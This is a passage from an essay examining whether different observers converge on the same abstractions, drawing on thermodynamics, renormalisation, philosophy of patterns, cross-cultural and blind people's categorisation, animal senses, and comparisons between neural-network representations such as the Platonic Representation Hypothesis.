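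The argument in *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* also supports Wentworth's view that even a superintelligence would fall back on the conserved quantities, and it doesn't mention collisions. Take a function with a million input bits and one output bit, and let a coin flip decide its output for each possible input. Someone who knows the whole function and all but 50 of the input bits still faces 2⁵⁰ possible inputs, almost exactly half of which give the output 1, so they have only about 10⁻¹⁵ bits of information about the answer. If the function is instead a majority vote and the million bits are random votes, someone who has seen all but 50 of them can name the winner correctly about 99.8 per cent of the time. Nearly all functions are like the coin-flip function, so an observer with any gaps in its data has to rely on the few that are like the majority vote. Pressure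 is one of these, since it averages over a huge number of molecules.

The argument has exceptions that depend on the observer's speed and the density of the gas. An observer that acted within a fraction of a nanosecond could still use the details of the molecules' motion, just as the faster observer in the two-speed example had an extra bit to track. It would have to be very close to the gas, because light travels only about 4 centimetres in 0.15 nanoseconds. At a trillionth of atmospheric pressure, a molecule would travel about 68 kilometres between collisions if no wall got in the way, so Soto's observer, who cares about one particular molecule, would have good reason to follow it.

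Small measurement errors grow more slowly in other systems. Heninger (2023) made a similar calculation for pinball and found that the error in the ball's position grows about five-fold with each bounce off a disk. An error the size of an atom takes 12 bounces to become as large as the disks. Sensors a million times more precise would let an observer predict the ball's path for eight or nine more bounces, so a precise observer could use details that a less precise one has to ignore. Air at ordinary pressure is close to the best case for the claim that sharper senses make no difference, and one can't assume that errors grow as fast elsewhere.

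### Different materials with the same large-scale behaviour

Chaos limits how far an observer can follow the small-scale details of one system. Physicists use a method called renormalisation to find out which small-scale details affect the large scale. They group neighbouring parts of a material into blocks, describe how the blocks affect each other, then group those blocks into larger ones and repeat the process.

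In a long row of tiny magnets, each magnet may tend to point the same way as its neighbours. If the correlation between neighbours is 0.9, magnets two places apart have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so removing every second magnet leaves a row of the same kind with a correlation of 0.81 between neighbours. Another round lowers the correlation to 0.66, and after six rounds it is about 0.001. If the correlations in a second row alternate between 0.95 and 0.85, one round of removal makes them all 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.81. From then on, the second row is practically indistinguishable from the first.

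Unlike the row, three-dimensional materials can have a critical temperature, at which repeated grouping leads to a description that no longer changes from one round to the next. Close to this temperature, most differences between materials shrink with each round, and only a few quantities grow, such as the distance from the critical temperature. Materials with the same unchanging description behave alike on large scales, which physicists call universality.

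Carbon dioxide and crystals of manganese fluoride are an example. Under enough pressure, carbon dioxide can exist as a liquid and a vapour side by side. The difference between their densities shrinks as the temperature rises and disappears at 31 °C. In manganese fluoride, the atoms act as small magnets that point alternately up and down along one axis, and this order disappears at about −206 °C. Near the critical temperature *T*c, the density difference and the strength of the magnetic order both follow the same law:

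$$\text{size} \propto (T_c - T)^{\beta}, \qquad \beta \approx 0.33$$

Each time the temperature gets ten times closer to the critical temperature, both quantities fall to a little less than half. One material is a fluid and the other is a magnetic solid, and the forces between their particles have almost nothing in common.

Renormalisation also involves choices, since the physicist decides how to form the blocks, how large to make them and which small terms to drop. These choices change the intermediate descriptions but not the exponent β, which experimenters measure directly, without forming any blocks. Different sensible ways of calculating β also agree. A sensible way has to build its blocks out of neighbouring magnets, because grouping magnets from random places in the crystal would give nothing useful. Wentworth makes the same assumption about locality when he defends his choice of split,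 and here it leads to a number that experimenters can check.

Universality has a narrow scope, however. The critical temperatures of the two materials are more than 200 degrees apart, and away from those temperatures the materials have little in common. Universality shows that an observer working at a large scale can often ignore small-scale details, but it gives no reason to expect every observer to work at a large scale.

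### Levels that predict themselves

A more general test is whether a large-scale description can predict its own future as well as the full details could. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) compare a description that passes this test to software. When a computer runs *c* = *a* + *b*, the result depends on the values of *a* and *b*, not on the state of any particular electron. They ask which natural systems have levels that work like this.

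Let *X* be the detailed history of a system and *Z* a coarse-graining of it. The level *Z* is informationally closed if

$$I(Z_{\text{past}}; Z_{\text{future}}) = I(X_{\text{past}}; Z_{\text{future}})$$

In other words, someone who already knows the past of *Z* gains nothing from the details when predicting its future. Rosas and colleagues also define causal closure. They group the histories of *Z* by their forecasts for *Z*, and then group the detailed histories of *X* by their forecasts for *Z*. *Z* is causally closed if the two sets of groups match one to one, so that every difference that matters to the future of *Z* is visible in *Z* itself. They prove that the two kinds of closure are equivalent. They also prove that if *Z* depends only on the current state of *X*, one can find the best theory of a closed level by simplifying the best theory of the details, without starting again from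 data. They relate this property to renormalisation.

Their example is a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability *q*. If 30 of 40 molecules are in the left chamber, the probability that one moves to the right at the next step is 3*q*/4, whichever 30 they are. The number of molecules in the left chamber is therefore a closed level, and knowing which molecules are there does not improve the forecast.

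Closure can't select a level without help from an observer, because too many levels pass the test. Whether one particular molecule is in the left chamber is also a closed level, because its chance of moving at the next step is *q*/40 wherever the others are. So is the number of molecules in the left chamber from any chosen subset. With 40 molecules there are over a trillion subsets, and the current value of each count predicts its next value as well as the full arrangement of molecules does. Closure rules out many bad descriptions, but it isn't a reason for Soto's observer to stop watching his molecule and count the rest.

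Rosas and colleagues expect systems to have several closed levels. In another of their examples, a walker moves at random around a network of tightly connected communities, two with 10 nodes and three with 20. The walker's exact node, its community and the size of its community are all closed levels, each a coarse-graining of the one before. Some closed levels are trivial, such as pure noise, which is closed because the finer details don't help to predict it. Rosas and colleagues therefore compare levels by the computations they carry out, and by that standard noise is equivalent to a constant.

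Choosing between the non-trivial levels requires considering how hard each is to control. Rosas and colleagues point out that it is almost impossible to change the momentum of one chosen molecule in a glass of water, but easy to warm the whole glass. The molecule's momentum and the water's temperature are both real quantities, but physics makes the temperature far easier to control. This favours the same levels for most observers, although the difficulties would be different for an observer with unusual tools.

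Another example from *Software in the natural world*, a ring of black and white cells, shows that predicting a quantity and measuring it are separate problems. At each step, a cell becomes black if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are black, and white otherwise. Under this rule, whether the total number of black cells is odd or even never changes, so anyone who knows it now can predict it perfectly at every later step. But if the colours are random, an observer who can't see one of the cells can only guess whether the total is odd or even. The energy of a gas is also conserved, but you can estimate it from a small sample. A conserved quantity is therefore useful to observers with imperfect sensors only if they can estimate it from incomplete data. The redundancy condition on natural latents captures this requirement when the system is split into regions of space,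 but not when the parts are the whole system at different times.

Exact closure is also fragile. Rosas and colleagues show that the energy of a collection of magnets is a closed level, but they assume for simplicity that swapping any two magnets leaves the energy the same. The result fails for a ring of six magnets that interact only with their neighbours. An arrangement with three adjacent magnets up and three down has the same energy as one with five up and one down, since each has two places where neighbours disagree. Flipping the single down magnet in the second arrangement removes both disagreements and lowers the energy, but no single flip lowers it in the first. The current energy therefore doesn't determine the probabilities of the next energy. Most of the levels that people use, such as weather fronts or prices, are presumably closed only approximately, and a theorem about exact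 closure doesn't determine how much error to allow.

Closure also depends on which details the observer includes in *X*. Rosas and colleagues warn that if *X* leaves something out, a causally closed level is only a best guess about what causes what. Jaynes's earlier chemist would have found that pressure, volume and temperature formed a closed level for argon, and would have believed this until someone introduced the pistons.

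### Patterns that exist at a scale

Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) gives a reason to think a pattern can be real even if it appears only at the scale an observer has chosen. On his account, a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone ever finds that description.

Dennett illustrates this with pictures of black and white bars, made of dots and spoiled by different amounts of noise. Listing all the dots in a 900-dot picture takes 900 bits. If a random 1 per cent of the dots have the wrong colour, describing the bars takes a few bits and describing the errors takes about 73 more. With 25 per cent wrong, the errors take about 730 bits, so the description is still shorter than the full list, and the bars are still a real pattern. With 50 per cent wrong, the description is no shorter than the list, and there is no pattern.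 None of this depends on who is looking. Dennett accepts that creatures with other senses or interests might easily see patterns that people miss, but he says those patterns were there all along.

In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross argue that what exists is relative to scale. There are no cats at the scale of quantum physics, and no mountains at the scales that matter in astrophysics, but at their own scales cats and mountains are as real as anything else. Ladyman and Ross also hold that a pattern is real only if it supports predictions about cases beyond the data. The test is whether some physically possible device could compute those predictions, so a pattern can be real even if human brains are too small to find it.

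These views allow a pattern to depend on scale without depending on opinion. Similarly, a passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, and both figures are correct. The natural abstraction hypothesis also needs different minds to find the same patterns, but minds that work at different scales could each find real patterns and have few in common. Dennett allows two people to find different patterns even in the same data, one with a short description that makes many errors and the other with a longer description that makes fewer. He thinks there need be no further fact about which of them is right. His account therefore supports the claim that the patterns exist in the world, but not the claim that different minds will settle on the same ones.

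### Is coarse-graining the observer's choice?

A sceptic can reply that the observer's choices enter before any pattern appears. A molecule's position can take a continuous range of values, so a gas has infinitely many microstates. To count them, a physicist has to divide the range into small cells, and classical mechanics doesn't determine how large the cells should be. If the physicist skips this step and calculates the entropy from the exact probabilities of the microstates, the entropy never increases. On this reading, the growth of entropy and the large-scale description that goes with it come from the observer's decision to ignore the finer details.

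This argument conflates the choice of cell size with the choice of large-scale variables. The choice of cell size is as harmless as the choice between metres and yards. Smaller cells add the same amount to a gas's entropy before and after a change, so the amount cancels out, and mixing the two kinds of argon still yields 11.5 J/K for the chemist with whifnium. Quantum theory also sets a natural cell size, through Planck's constant. The choice of large-scale variables does matter, because it determines whether the entropy of mixing is 11.5 J/K or zero.

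Rovelli (2015), in *Is Time's Arrow Perspectival?*, argues that this second choice isn't free either. It depends on how a system physically interacts with whatever is outside it. A cup of hot tea cools regardless of what anyone knows about its molecules. In another of his examples, if a box of air pushes on a single ordinary piston, the air's volume is the variable that matters. If the air pushes on two pistons, one with a filter that lets oxygen through and one with a filter that lets nitrogen through, the amounts of the two gases matter separately, and a different entropy describes what happens. This is Jaynes's example with gases that everyone knows about. The coarse-graining is relative to the observer, but physical facts about the observer's sensors and tools determine it.

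The observer's computing power is another physical limit. The Wolfram Institute's *Computational Foundations for the Second Law of Thermodynamics* attributes the second law to observers who can't compute enough to find the order in the motion of molecules, so the motion looks random to them. It allows that the motion might look different to other observers, or to humans with future technology. But more computation can't replace missing data, and in ordinary air quantum mechanics makes the data such an observer would need unavailable.

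Rovelli goes further than Jaynes and suggests that the difference between past and future could itself depend on the observer. The laws that govern molecules work equally well in both directions of time, and physicists usually explain the difference by saying the universe began in a very special state of low entropy. Rovelli proposes that this state may have been ordinary and that our way of interacting with the universe is special instead.

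He illustrates this with a box of distinguishable balls that bounce around from time *a* to time *b*. Suppose the balls in the right half at time *a* are painted yellow. An observer that responds only to yellow balls finds them all on the right at time *a* and spread throughout the box at time *b*, so entropy rises. Now suppose the balls in the left half at time *b* are painted red. An observer that responds only to red balls finds them spread out at time *a* and gathered on the left at time *b*. If time runs in the direction of increasing entropy, it runs one way for the first observer and the opposite way for the second, although both are watching the same balls.

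Most subsets of the balls show no such trend, so Rovelli has to explain why people belong to one of the special subsystems. He answers that memory, evolution and life need entropy to increase, so creatures like us could exist only in such subsystems. He first suggested the idea in *Why do we remember the past and not the future?* (2014), and it remains a conjecture. *Where was past low-entropy?* (2018) calls it intuitively obvious, but *Pre-big-bang black-hole remnants and the past low entropy* (2018) concedes that the original argument left unclear in what sense our subsystem is special enough. *The layers that build up the notion of time* (2021) calls the possibility "speculative but intriguing".

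If the conjecture is true, the natural abstraction hypothesis fails, since some observers in our universe would disagree with us even about which events come first. Rovelli rejects the reply that our own variables are the natural ones. He says that people often call something natural because they are used to it, as with writing from left to right.

But Rovelli's example needs balls that an observer can tell apart. Molecules of the same isotope in the same state are exactly alike, so no force can act on a chosen few and ignore the rest. Real observers can single out oxygen, or one isotope of argon, but not the molecules that were on the right at noon. The philosopher David Albert objected similarly that nature has only a few fundamental forces. Rovelli answered that those few forces open innumerable channels. Human eyes pick out three variables from the vast range of possible light waves,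 and a radio can tune to a single band. But people can build receivers for the other bands, as they did with thermal cameras, while nobody could build a detector for Rovelli's red balls without the paint.

The physicist Jim Hartle asked whether our interactions pick out averages of conserved quantities over regions of space and time, which would leave less room for observers to differ. Rovelli replied that such averages still carry a very large amount of information, so observers could differ in which ones they respond to. Even if they do, the list of conserved quantities, on which Wentworth's argument about the gas depends, is the same for all of them. People and the instruments they build also run on the same flow of energy from the Sun and keep their records in the same direction of time. Observers who disagreed with them about past and future would have to interact with the world quite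 differently, and Rovelli's examples of such observers are imaginary balls in a box.

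## Evidence from people and other animals

Rovelli's observers are imaginary, but real observers also differ in their interests, data, senses and speeds. Researchers have compared many groups of people and animals that differ in these ways, although two groups rarely differ in only one of them.

### Tree experts with different jobs

Medin, Lynch and colleagues (1997), in *Categorization and Reasoning among Tree Experts*, studied tree experts from the Chicago area who worked with trees for different purposes. Taxonomists research and teach about trees, landscapers choose them to suit a site, and park maintenance workers plant and prune them and remove diseased ones. Each expert sorted the names of 48 kinds of tree into groups.

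Experts in all three occupations tended to group trees of the same genus together, such as oaks or maples. The occupations differed more in how they combined genera into larger groups. Taxonomists and maintenance workers both sorted by physical features but weighted them differently. Landscapers sorted by use, such as whether a tree suits a street.

The experts then judged which trees would share an unfamiliar property. Taxonomists and maintenance workers reasoned in line with the groups they had made, but landscapers didn't, presumably because they knew that two good street trees need not have similar biology. So the landscapers had more than one way of classifying trees, and their job affected which one they used to sort the cards.

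In *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought*, Coley, Medin and colleagues (1996) gave Chicago experts from the same occupations a harder problem. One new disease affects white pine and weeping willow, another affects two kinds of birch, and the expert has to say which will probably affect more of the other kinds of tree. Someone who reasons from classification should choose the first disease, because a pine and a willow represent trees in general better than two birches do. Taxonomists chose the more varied pair 86 per cent of the time, landscapers 71 per cent and maintenance workers only 27 per cent. The maintenance workers often argued that birches catch diseases easily and are common in the city, giving a birch disease more chances to spread. Education didn't explain the difference, since experts with and without college degrees answered alike.

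These percentages may overstate the difference between occupations. In *Expertise and category-based induction*, Proffitt, Coley and Medin (2000) used three versions of the task and found that tree experts had little or no overall preference for varied pairs. The experts mostly considered whether and how a disease would spread to close relatives of the affected trees.

Experience also affects which trees people consider good examples of a tree. In *Tall is typical*, Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000) asked 24 experts and 20 novices to rate 48 trees. Novices favoured familiar trees, and experts favoured tall trees that weren't weedy. Neither group favoured the trees that most resemble other trees, which a purely statistical summary would put at the centre.

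### Plants and animals in different cultures

The Chicago experts all share a language. It is more impressive when peoples with separate histories classify nature in the same way. In the 1920s, the biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished 137 bird species in the Arfak Mountains of New Guinea, and the people who lived there had 136 names for them.

Berlin, Breedlove and Raven, an anthropologist and two botanists, studied the plant names of the Tzeltal Maya in southern Mexico. In 1966 they reported that only about a third of the names they sampled matched a single botanical species, and they doubted that folk and scientific classifications had much in common. After further work on how the Tzeltal system is organised, they raised the figure to about 60 per cent. Berlin came to think that the gaps between common kinds of plants and animals are so obvious that anyone living among them will name the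 same kinds.

People agree less about broader groups. In several Maya, Native American and other US populations, people's classifications of local species correlate with scientific taxonomy at 0.75 on average at the level of oaks and robins, but only at about 0.5 when broader groups are included. The Itza' Maya of Guatemala put bats with birds, and the Kalam of New Guinea don't count the cassowary, a large flightless bird, as a bird.

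Coley and colleagues compared Itza' Maya, who farm and hunt in the rainforest, with students at Northwestern University. They tested how confidently people extend a fact about a narrow group to a wider one, such as from trout to all fish. In both populations, confidence was high for groups such as trout or oak and dropped sharply for anything wider. The students' answers were surprising because the students knew little about nature. In one survey, fewer than half of the students were at all familiar with the alder or the larch, which are common near the campus.

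The students can't have learned this from their experience of trees. Coley and colleagues suspect that they got it from English, in which "oak" is a single word and its subtypes have compound names such as "red oak". Atran, Estin and colleagues think that people attribute a hidden essence to each such kind, partly regardless of experience, and that this tendency may have evolved. On either explanation, some of the agreement comes from people rather than plants. The names that Mayr and Berlin studied are better evidence that the world matters too, because scientists and local people drew the same boundaries independently.

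The Itza' and US students reasoned differently about disease. When asked which of two diseases would spread to all other mammals, students at the University of Michigan chose the one that affected the more varied pair of mammals 96 per cent of the time, and the Itza' chose it 35 per cent of the time. One Itza' woman argued that rats and mice are close companions and would infect each other, while tapirs and squirrels would probably catch the disease only if a bat bit them. The Itza' did understand the value of varied samples, since they preferred to inspect cobs from two different bags before buying several bags of corn.

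Knowledge seems to explain more of these differences than culture does. US bird experts sorted birds more like the Itza' than like US students. This fits Wentworth's claim that observers converge as they become more capable, although the capability here was limited to one subject.

Groups with the same knowledge can also use it differently. Medin, Ross and colleagues (2006), in *Folkbiology of Freshwater Fish*, compared Menominee fish experts in Wisconsin with experts from the majority culture. When asked about pairs of fish at a fast pace, the Menominee experts described more ways in which one species affects another. The difference largely disappeared at a slower pace. A researcher using a card-sorting task could easily have mistaken this difference for one in concepts.

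### Can several classifications be right?

The philosopher John Dupré, in *The Disorder of Things* (1993), argues that there are many correct ways to classify the same organisms, and that the right one depends on one's purpose. He calls this view promiscuous realism. Botanists used to put garlic and onions in the lily family, but a cook has no use for a category that includes both garlic and lilies. Timber merchants sell wood from several genera as cedar. Dupré says the cook's and the merchant's categories reflect real similarities, just as the botanist's do. He also thinks biology needs several classifications, since grouping organisms by ancestry can give different results from grouping them by whether they interbreed.

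Robert Wilson replied in *Promiscuous Realism* (1996) that disagreements among biologists don't establish so much pluralism, because one can integrate their criteria. Richard Boyd's theory of natural kinds suggests how. Members of a species tend to share many features because mechanisms such as inheritance and interbreeding keep those features together. Biologists who start from different features therefore often arrive at the same groups. Another worry is that Dupré's view accepts too many kinds, since almost any grouping serves someone's purpose.

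Dupré's view is compatible with some classifications being more natural than others. An oak can be identified from its leaves, bark, acorns or DNA, and knowing that a tree is an oak allows predictions about all of them. "Street tree" is a real category too, but it allows far fewer predictions, and the landscapers dropped it when they had to reason about biology. Of the two, only "oak" comes close to being a natural latent over the many features of a tree. Dupré could reply that counting predictions favours people who are curious about biology, much as Soto objected that counting informative variables can't break ties. But some of the features that oaks share are also useful to cooks, loggers and squirrels.

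### What people blind from birth know about appearance

People who have been blind from birth lack much of the data that sighted people use. John Locke thought that no explanation could make such a person understand light and colour. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) gave 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people the names of 30 animals to sort by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. Sighted participants consistently grouped polar bears, sheep and swans as white animals, while blind participants formed no such groups.

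Blind and sighted people agreed most about the animals' shape, which sighted people found the hardest to describe. If blind people learned about appearance mainly from descriptions, they should have done best on colour, which was the easiest to describe. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer how an animal looks from the kind of animal it is. This works well for shape, because nearly all birds have wings, but badly for colour, because an animal's kind is a poor guide to its colour.

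The participants' mistakes support this explanation. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe has the most different shape, 65 per cent of sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63 per cent of blind participants chose the giraffe. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. Most blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, while most sighted participants said that they have skin. Shark scales are too fine to see easily.

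Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, explained the poor result on colour more simply, arguing that ordinary language doesn't help anyone learn the typical colours of animals. Under either explanation, blind people lack facts about particular animals, which is different from lacking the concept of colour.

Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, tested the concept more directly. Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, reports that only half of the 20 blind participants said that bananas are yellow, compared with nearly all of the 19 sighted ones. The participants then imagined an island with unfamiliar gems and tools. Both groups expected two gems of the same kind to share a colour. They expected the same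 of two manufactured objects if the colour served a purpose, but not if it was decorative. Blind and sighted people therefore had much the same understanding of why things have the colours they do.

A 2025 follow-up, *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, found a similar pattern. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects were likely to have. Both groups estimated more colours for a fairy-tale book than for an instruction manual. On average, a blind person's estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for another sighted person's. When explaining their answers, sighted people often mentioned objects they owned, while blind people reasoned from what the maker wanted, such as catching a child's attention.

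People can know an object's colour without relying on it to classify the object. Connolly, Gleitman and Thompson-Schill (2007) found that most of their blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables. But they did not use colour when sorting the same foods into groups, as *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* recounts. Blind and sighted people also differ in how similar they consider various animals, especially birds. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* connects this difference with studies of expertise, in which experts pay more attention to behaviour and ecology, while novices pay more attention to appearance. No one yet knows whether blind and sighted ornithologists would agree more closely.

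These studies are good evidence that people can acquire concepts for things they can't sense. But the blind participants grew up among sighted people and spoke a language with many colour words that sighted people had invented. The studies therefore support Wentworth's claim that capable observers can learn each other's concepts, at least if they can talk to each other. They don't show that a community of blind people would have come up with the concept of colour without sighted people.

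### Colour words

Sighted people also differ in how they divide colours. Many languages use one basic word for both green and blue, while Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue. For the World Color Survey, researchers asked speakers of 110 languages from non-industrial societies to name 330 coloured chips.

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, applied the information bottleneck to these answers. In their model, a speaker chooses a word for a colour, and a listener has to reconstruct the colour from the word. A richer vocabulary lets the listener reconstruct the colour more accurately but takes more bits to use. Each balance between accuracy and bits has a best possible way to divide up the colours, which can be calculated. The languages in the survey all came close to this optimum, and differences in how much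 weight each gives to accuracy explained much of the variation between them in the model. Regier, Kay and Khetarpal (2007) had earlier shifted each language's colour boundaries around the colour wheel while keeping their pattern the same. For most languages, the real boundaries grouped similar colours together better than the shifted ones.

The model measures a listener's errors by how different two colours look to people, so the apparent convergence on a common set of concepts, at different levels of detail, is evidence about observers with human eyes. It shows that such an observer has few good ways to divide colours, but an observer with other eyes would start from different distances between colours.

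How a language divides up colours also depends partly on what its speakers need to talk about. Twomey, Roberts and colleagues (2021), in *What we talk about when we talk about colors*, estimated how often speakers of 130 languages need to refer to each colour. Speakers needed to refer to some colours about 30 times as often as others, and most often to the colours of conspicuous objects such as ripe fruit. The estimates also varied between languages, partly in line with where the speakers live and the local plants and animals. Taking these needs into account improved predictions of where the boundaries between colour terms fall in each language.

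Twomey and colleagues inferred the needs from the colour vocabularies, not from recordings of conversation, so their estimates could also reflect other causes of variation. Separately, Gibson, Futrell and colleagues (2017) found in *Color naming across languages reflects color use* that people communicate warm colours more precisely than cool ones, and that the objects people pick out in photographs tend to be warmer in colour than their backgrounds. Needs seem to move the boundaries between colour words, but only within limits set by human vision.

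### Other senses

Honeybees have a different colour space from people. In experiments published in 1914, Karl von Frisch trained bees to find sugar water on a blue card among grey cards of many shades. The bees kept going to the blue card when it held no food, so they weren't relying on brightness. They couldn't tell red from dark grey. Later experiments with coloured lights showed that bees see ultraviolet as a separate colour. Their three kinds of light receptor respond most strongly at wavelengths of about 344, 436 and 544 nanometres, compared with roughly 420, 530 and 560 for people.

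Humans and bees both reduce the spectrum of light from a petal to three numbers, but different ones. A marsh marigold looks plain yellow to people, but only the outer parts of its petals reflect ultraviolet, so bees see a contrasting centre. Neither set of three numbers determines the other. The bee and the human are like Alice and Bob when each reads a bit that the other can't, and the agreement theorem gives no guarantee in that case. People learned about the markings by photographing flowers in ultraviolet light, much as Wentworth says they learned about infrared.

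Bees have also influenced which patterns exist for an observer to find. In *Does bee color vision predate the evolution of flower color?* (1996), Lars Chittka points out that various insects and crustaceans have similar receptors, although their lineages separated long before flowers existed. He concludes that flowers evolved colours to suit eyes that already existed. The markings on a marsh marigold are real, and anyone with the right camera can study them, but they exist because of how a particular kind of observer sees.

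Animals whose senses differ from ours can learn some human categories. Pigeons see ultraviolet light and have more kinds of colour receptor than people do. In *Natural Concepts in Pigeons* (1976), Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable rewarded pigeons for pecking at photographs that contained a tree, and the birds then picked out trees in photographs they had never seen. Other pigeons learned to recognise bodies of water or a particular person. The experimenters chose the categories, so the results don't show that pigeons would form them unprompted.

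*Fish as a Natural Category for People and Pigeons* (1980), a follow-up by Herrnstein and de Villiers, deals with part of this problem. Some pigeons learned to separate underwater photographs with fish from those without, while others learned an arbitrary division of the photographs. The first group learned faster. Pigeons don't hunt fish, so a special instinct for recognising them is unlikely. The comparison roughly measures how much less effort a natural category takes, which is what the softer version of the hypothesis from the debate with Harwood requires.

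Comparing people with bees and pigeons still means comparing related observers. All three detect light with proteins from the same ancient family, and all three evolved under the same Sun and had to find food and avoid danger. An observer with none of this history might find different categories easy.

### Other speeds

Animals also differ in how quickly they see. A light that flickers fast enough looks steady, and the rate at which this happens measures how finely an animal's vision divides time. In *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information* (2013), Healy, McNally and colleagues compared this rate across 34 vertebrate species. It was about 14 flashes a second for the European eel, 60 for people and 120 for the golden-mantled ground squirrel. Small animals with fast metabolisms tended to have the highest rates.

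The study measured vision rather than concepts, and a range of about nine to one is narrow by the standards of the two-speed example. If one observer in that example compares states one step apart and another compares states nine steps apart, both should keep the fast bit, since the second observer's error from keeping it is only about 0.07 bits. The same ratio matters more near the bit's timescale. An observer that compares states 100 steps apart does slightly better by keeping the bit, but one that compares states 900 steps apart should leave it out, because the error is 0.98 bits. Eels and squirrels should therefore differ mainly over events that last about as long as a flicker, such as the beat of an insect's wing.

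People also differ from one another in visual speed. In *The speed of sight*, Haarlem, O'Connell and colleagues (2024) found that some people see a light flashing about 35 times a second as steady, while others still see flicker at 60. Hardly anyone had noticed the difference in ordinary life, which suggests that a factor of two in visual speed has little effect on everyday concepts. No animal in Healy's comparison is close to thousands of times faster than another, so the effect of a gap that large remains untested.

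## Experiments that vary the data and tasks of neural networks

Researchers can choose what data an artificial neural network learns from and what task it learns, and can then examine everything inside it. This lets them come closer to changing one thing about an observer at a time than they could with an animal, whose eyes can't be replaced without changing the rest of it.

### How to compare two networks

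When a network processes an input such as a photograph, each of its layers turns the input into a list of numbers, called a representation. To compare two networks, researchers give both the same set of items and check whether items with similar representations in one also have similar representations in the other. They can't match the lists number by number, because the lists may differ in length and a given number in one has no particular counterpart in the other.

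One common measure is nearest-neighbour overlap. For each of *n* items, one finds the *k* other items with the closest representations in network A, does the same in network B, and calculates the fraction of neighbours that the two sets share. The score is the average over all items:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Suppose network A groups six animals by colour and network B groups them by kind. With *k* = 2, the neighbours are:

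| Animal | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swan | Polar bear, sheep | Crow, blackbird | 0 |
| Polar bear | Swan, sheep | Black bear, sheep | 1 |
| Sheep | Swan, polar bear | Black bear, polar bear | 1 |
| Crow | Blackbird, black bear | Swan, blackbird | 1 |
| Blackbird | Crow, black bear | Swan, crow | 1 |
| Black bear | Crow, blackbird | Polar bear, sheep | 0 |

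The networks share 4 neighbours out of a possible 12, so the score is 0.33. This is below chance, because each animal has only five possible neighbours and two networks that picked neighbours at random would score 2/5, or 0.4, on average. With 1,024 items and *k* = 10, the chance score is only about 0.01.

The overlap score doesn't measure how far apart the animals are. If all the birds were ten times further from the mammals in network B, every animal would keep its neighbours, so the score would stay the same. Other measures use all the distances. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all 15 pairs of animals in each network and correlates the two lists. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) makes a related comparison but gives most weight to the largest patterns of variation.

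### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared 78 vision models and found that the models that solved more of a standard set of visual tasks had more similar representations. They then gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models only the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures that the vision models represented as similar.

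They suggest three reasons for convergence. The more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions. The first reason resembles the result from the pixel game, in which agents with sufficiently varied goals all had to store the same information.

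Huh and colleagues also give a proof for an idealised world of separate events. It uses pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two events occur close together than they would by chance. If each event occurs in 10 per cent of time windows, they would coincide by chance in 1 per cent. If they actually coincide in 5 per cent, their pointwise mutual information is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Some networks learn by distinguishing observations that occur together from random pairs. With enough data, the similarity between such a network's representations of two events equals the events' pointwise mutual information, up to a constant. This holds whether the network receives the events as pixels or as words.

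The proof requires every event to have its own distinct observation, which means that all sensors must preserve everything about the events. Suppose instead that an observer can't distinguish the second event from a third, which is equally common and never occurs in the same window as either of the other two. For this observer, the second and third events merge into one that occurs in 20 per cent of windows, and its pointwise mutual information with the first event is only log₂ 2.5, or about 1.3 bits. The proof therefore leaves out differences in what sensors can distinguish, much as the agreement theorem in *Natural Latents* does by assuming shared observables.

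Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They note that touch could convey the shapes in a scene but not the colours, and they doubt that words can capture what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse. They suggest that two models can agree only as far as their inputs share information, and they found that more detailed captions increased the agreement between language and vision models. They also restrict the hypothesis to systems with many tasks, since a program that predicts protein structures may have little in common with one that keeps a car in its lane. Finally, they caution that AI researchers often try to imitate human thinking, which could make models converge on human-like representations even if other kinds are possible.

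The highest overlap between a language model and a vision model was 0.16 out of a possible 1. That is about 16 times what chance would give, but on average fewer than two of an item's ten neighbours matched. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

### Correcting for chance

Similarity scores can rise with the size of a network even if the representations have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes. Wider networks represent each item with a longer list of numbers, and when the number of items is fixed, longer lists contain more accidental correlations, which can raise scores on measures such as CKA. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of a high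 score. Two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, while two with 48 layers each allow 2,304.

They correct for this by shuffling the captions among the pictures and repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. Doing this many times shows what scores to expect from unrelated representations. They count only the part of the real score above that level as agreement.

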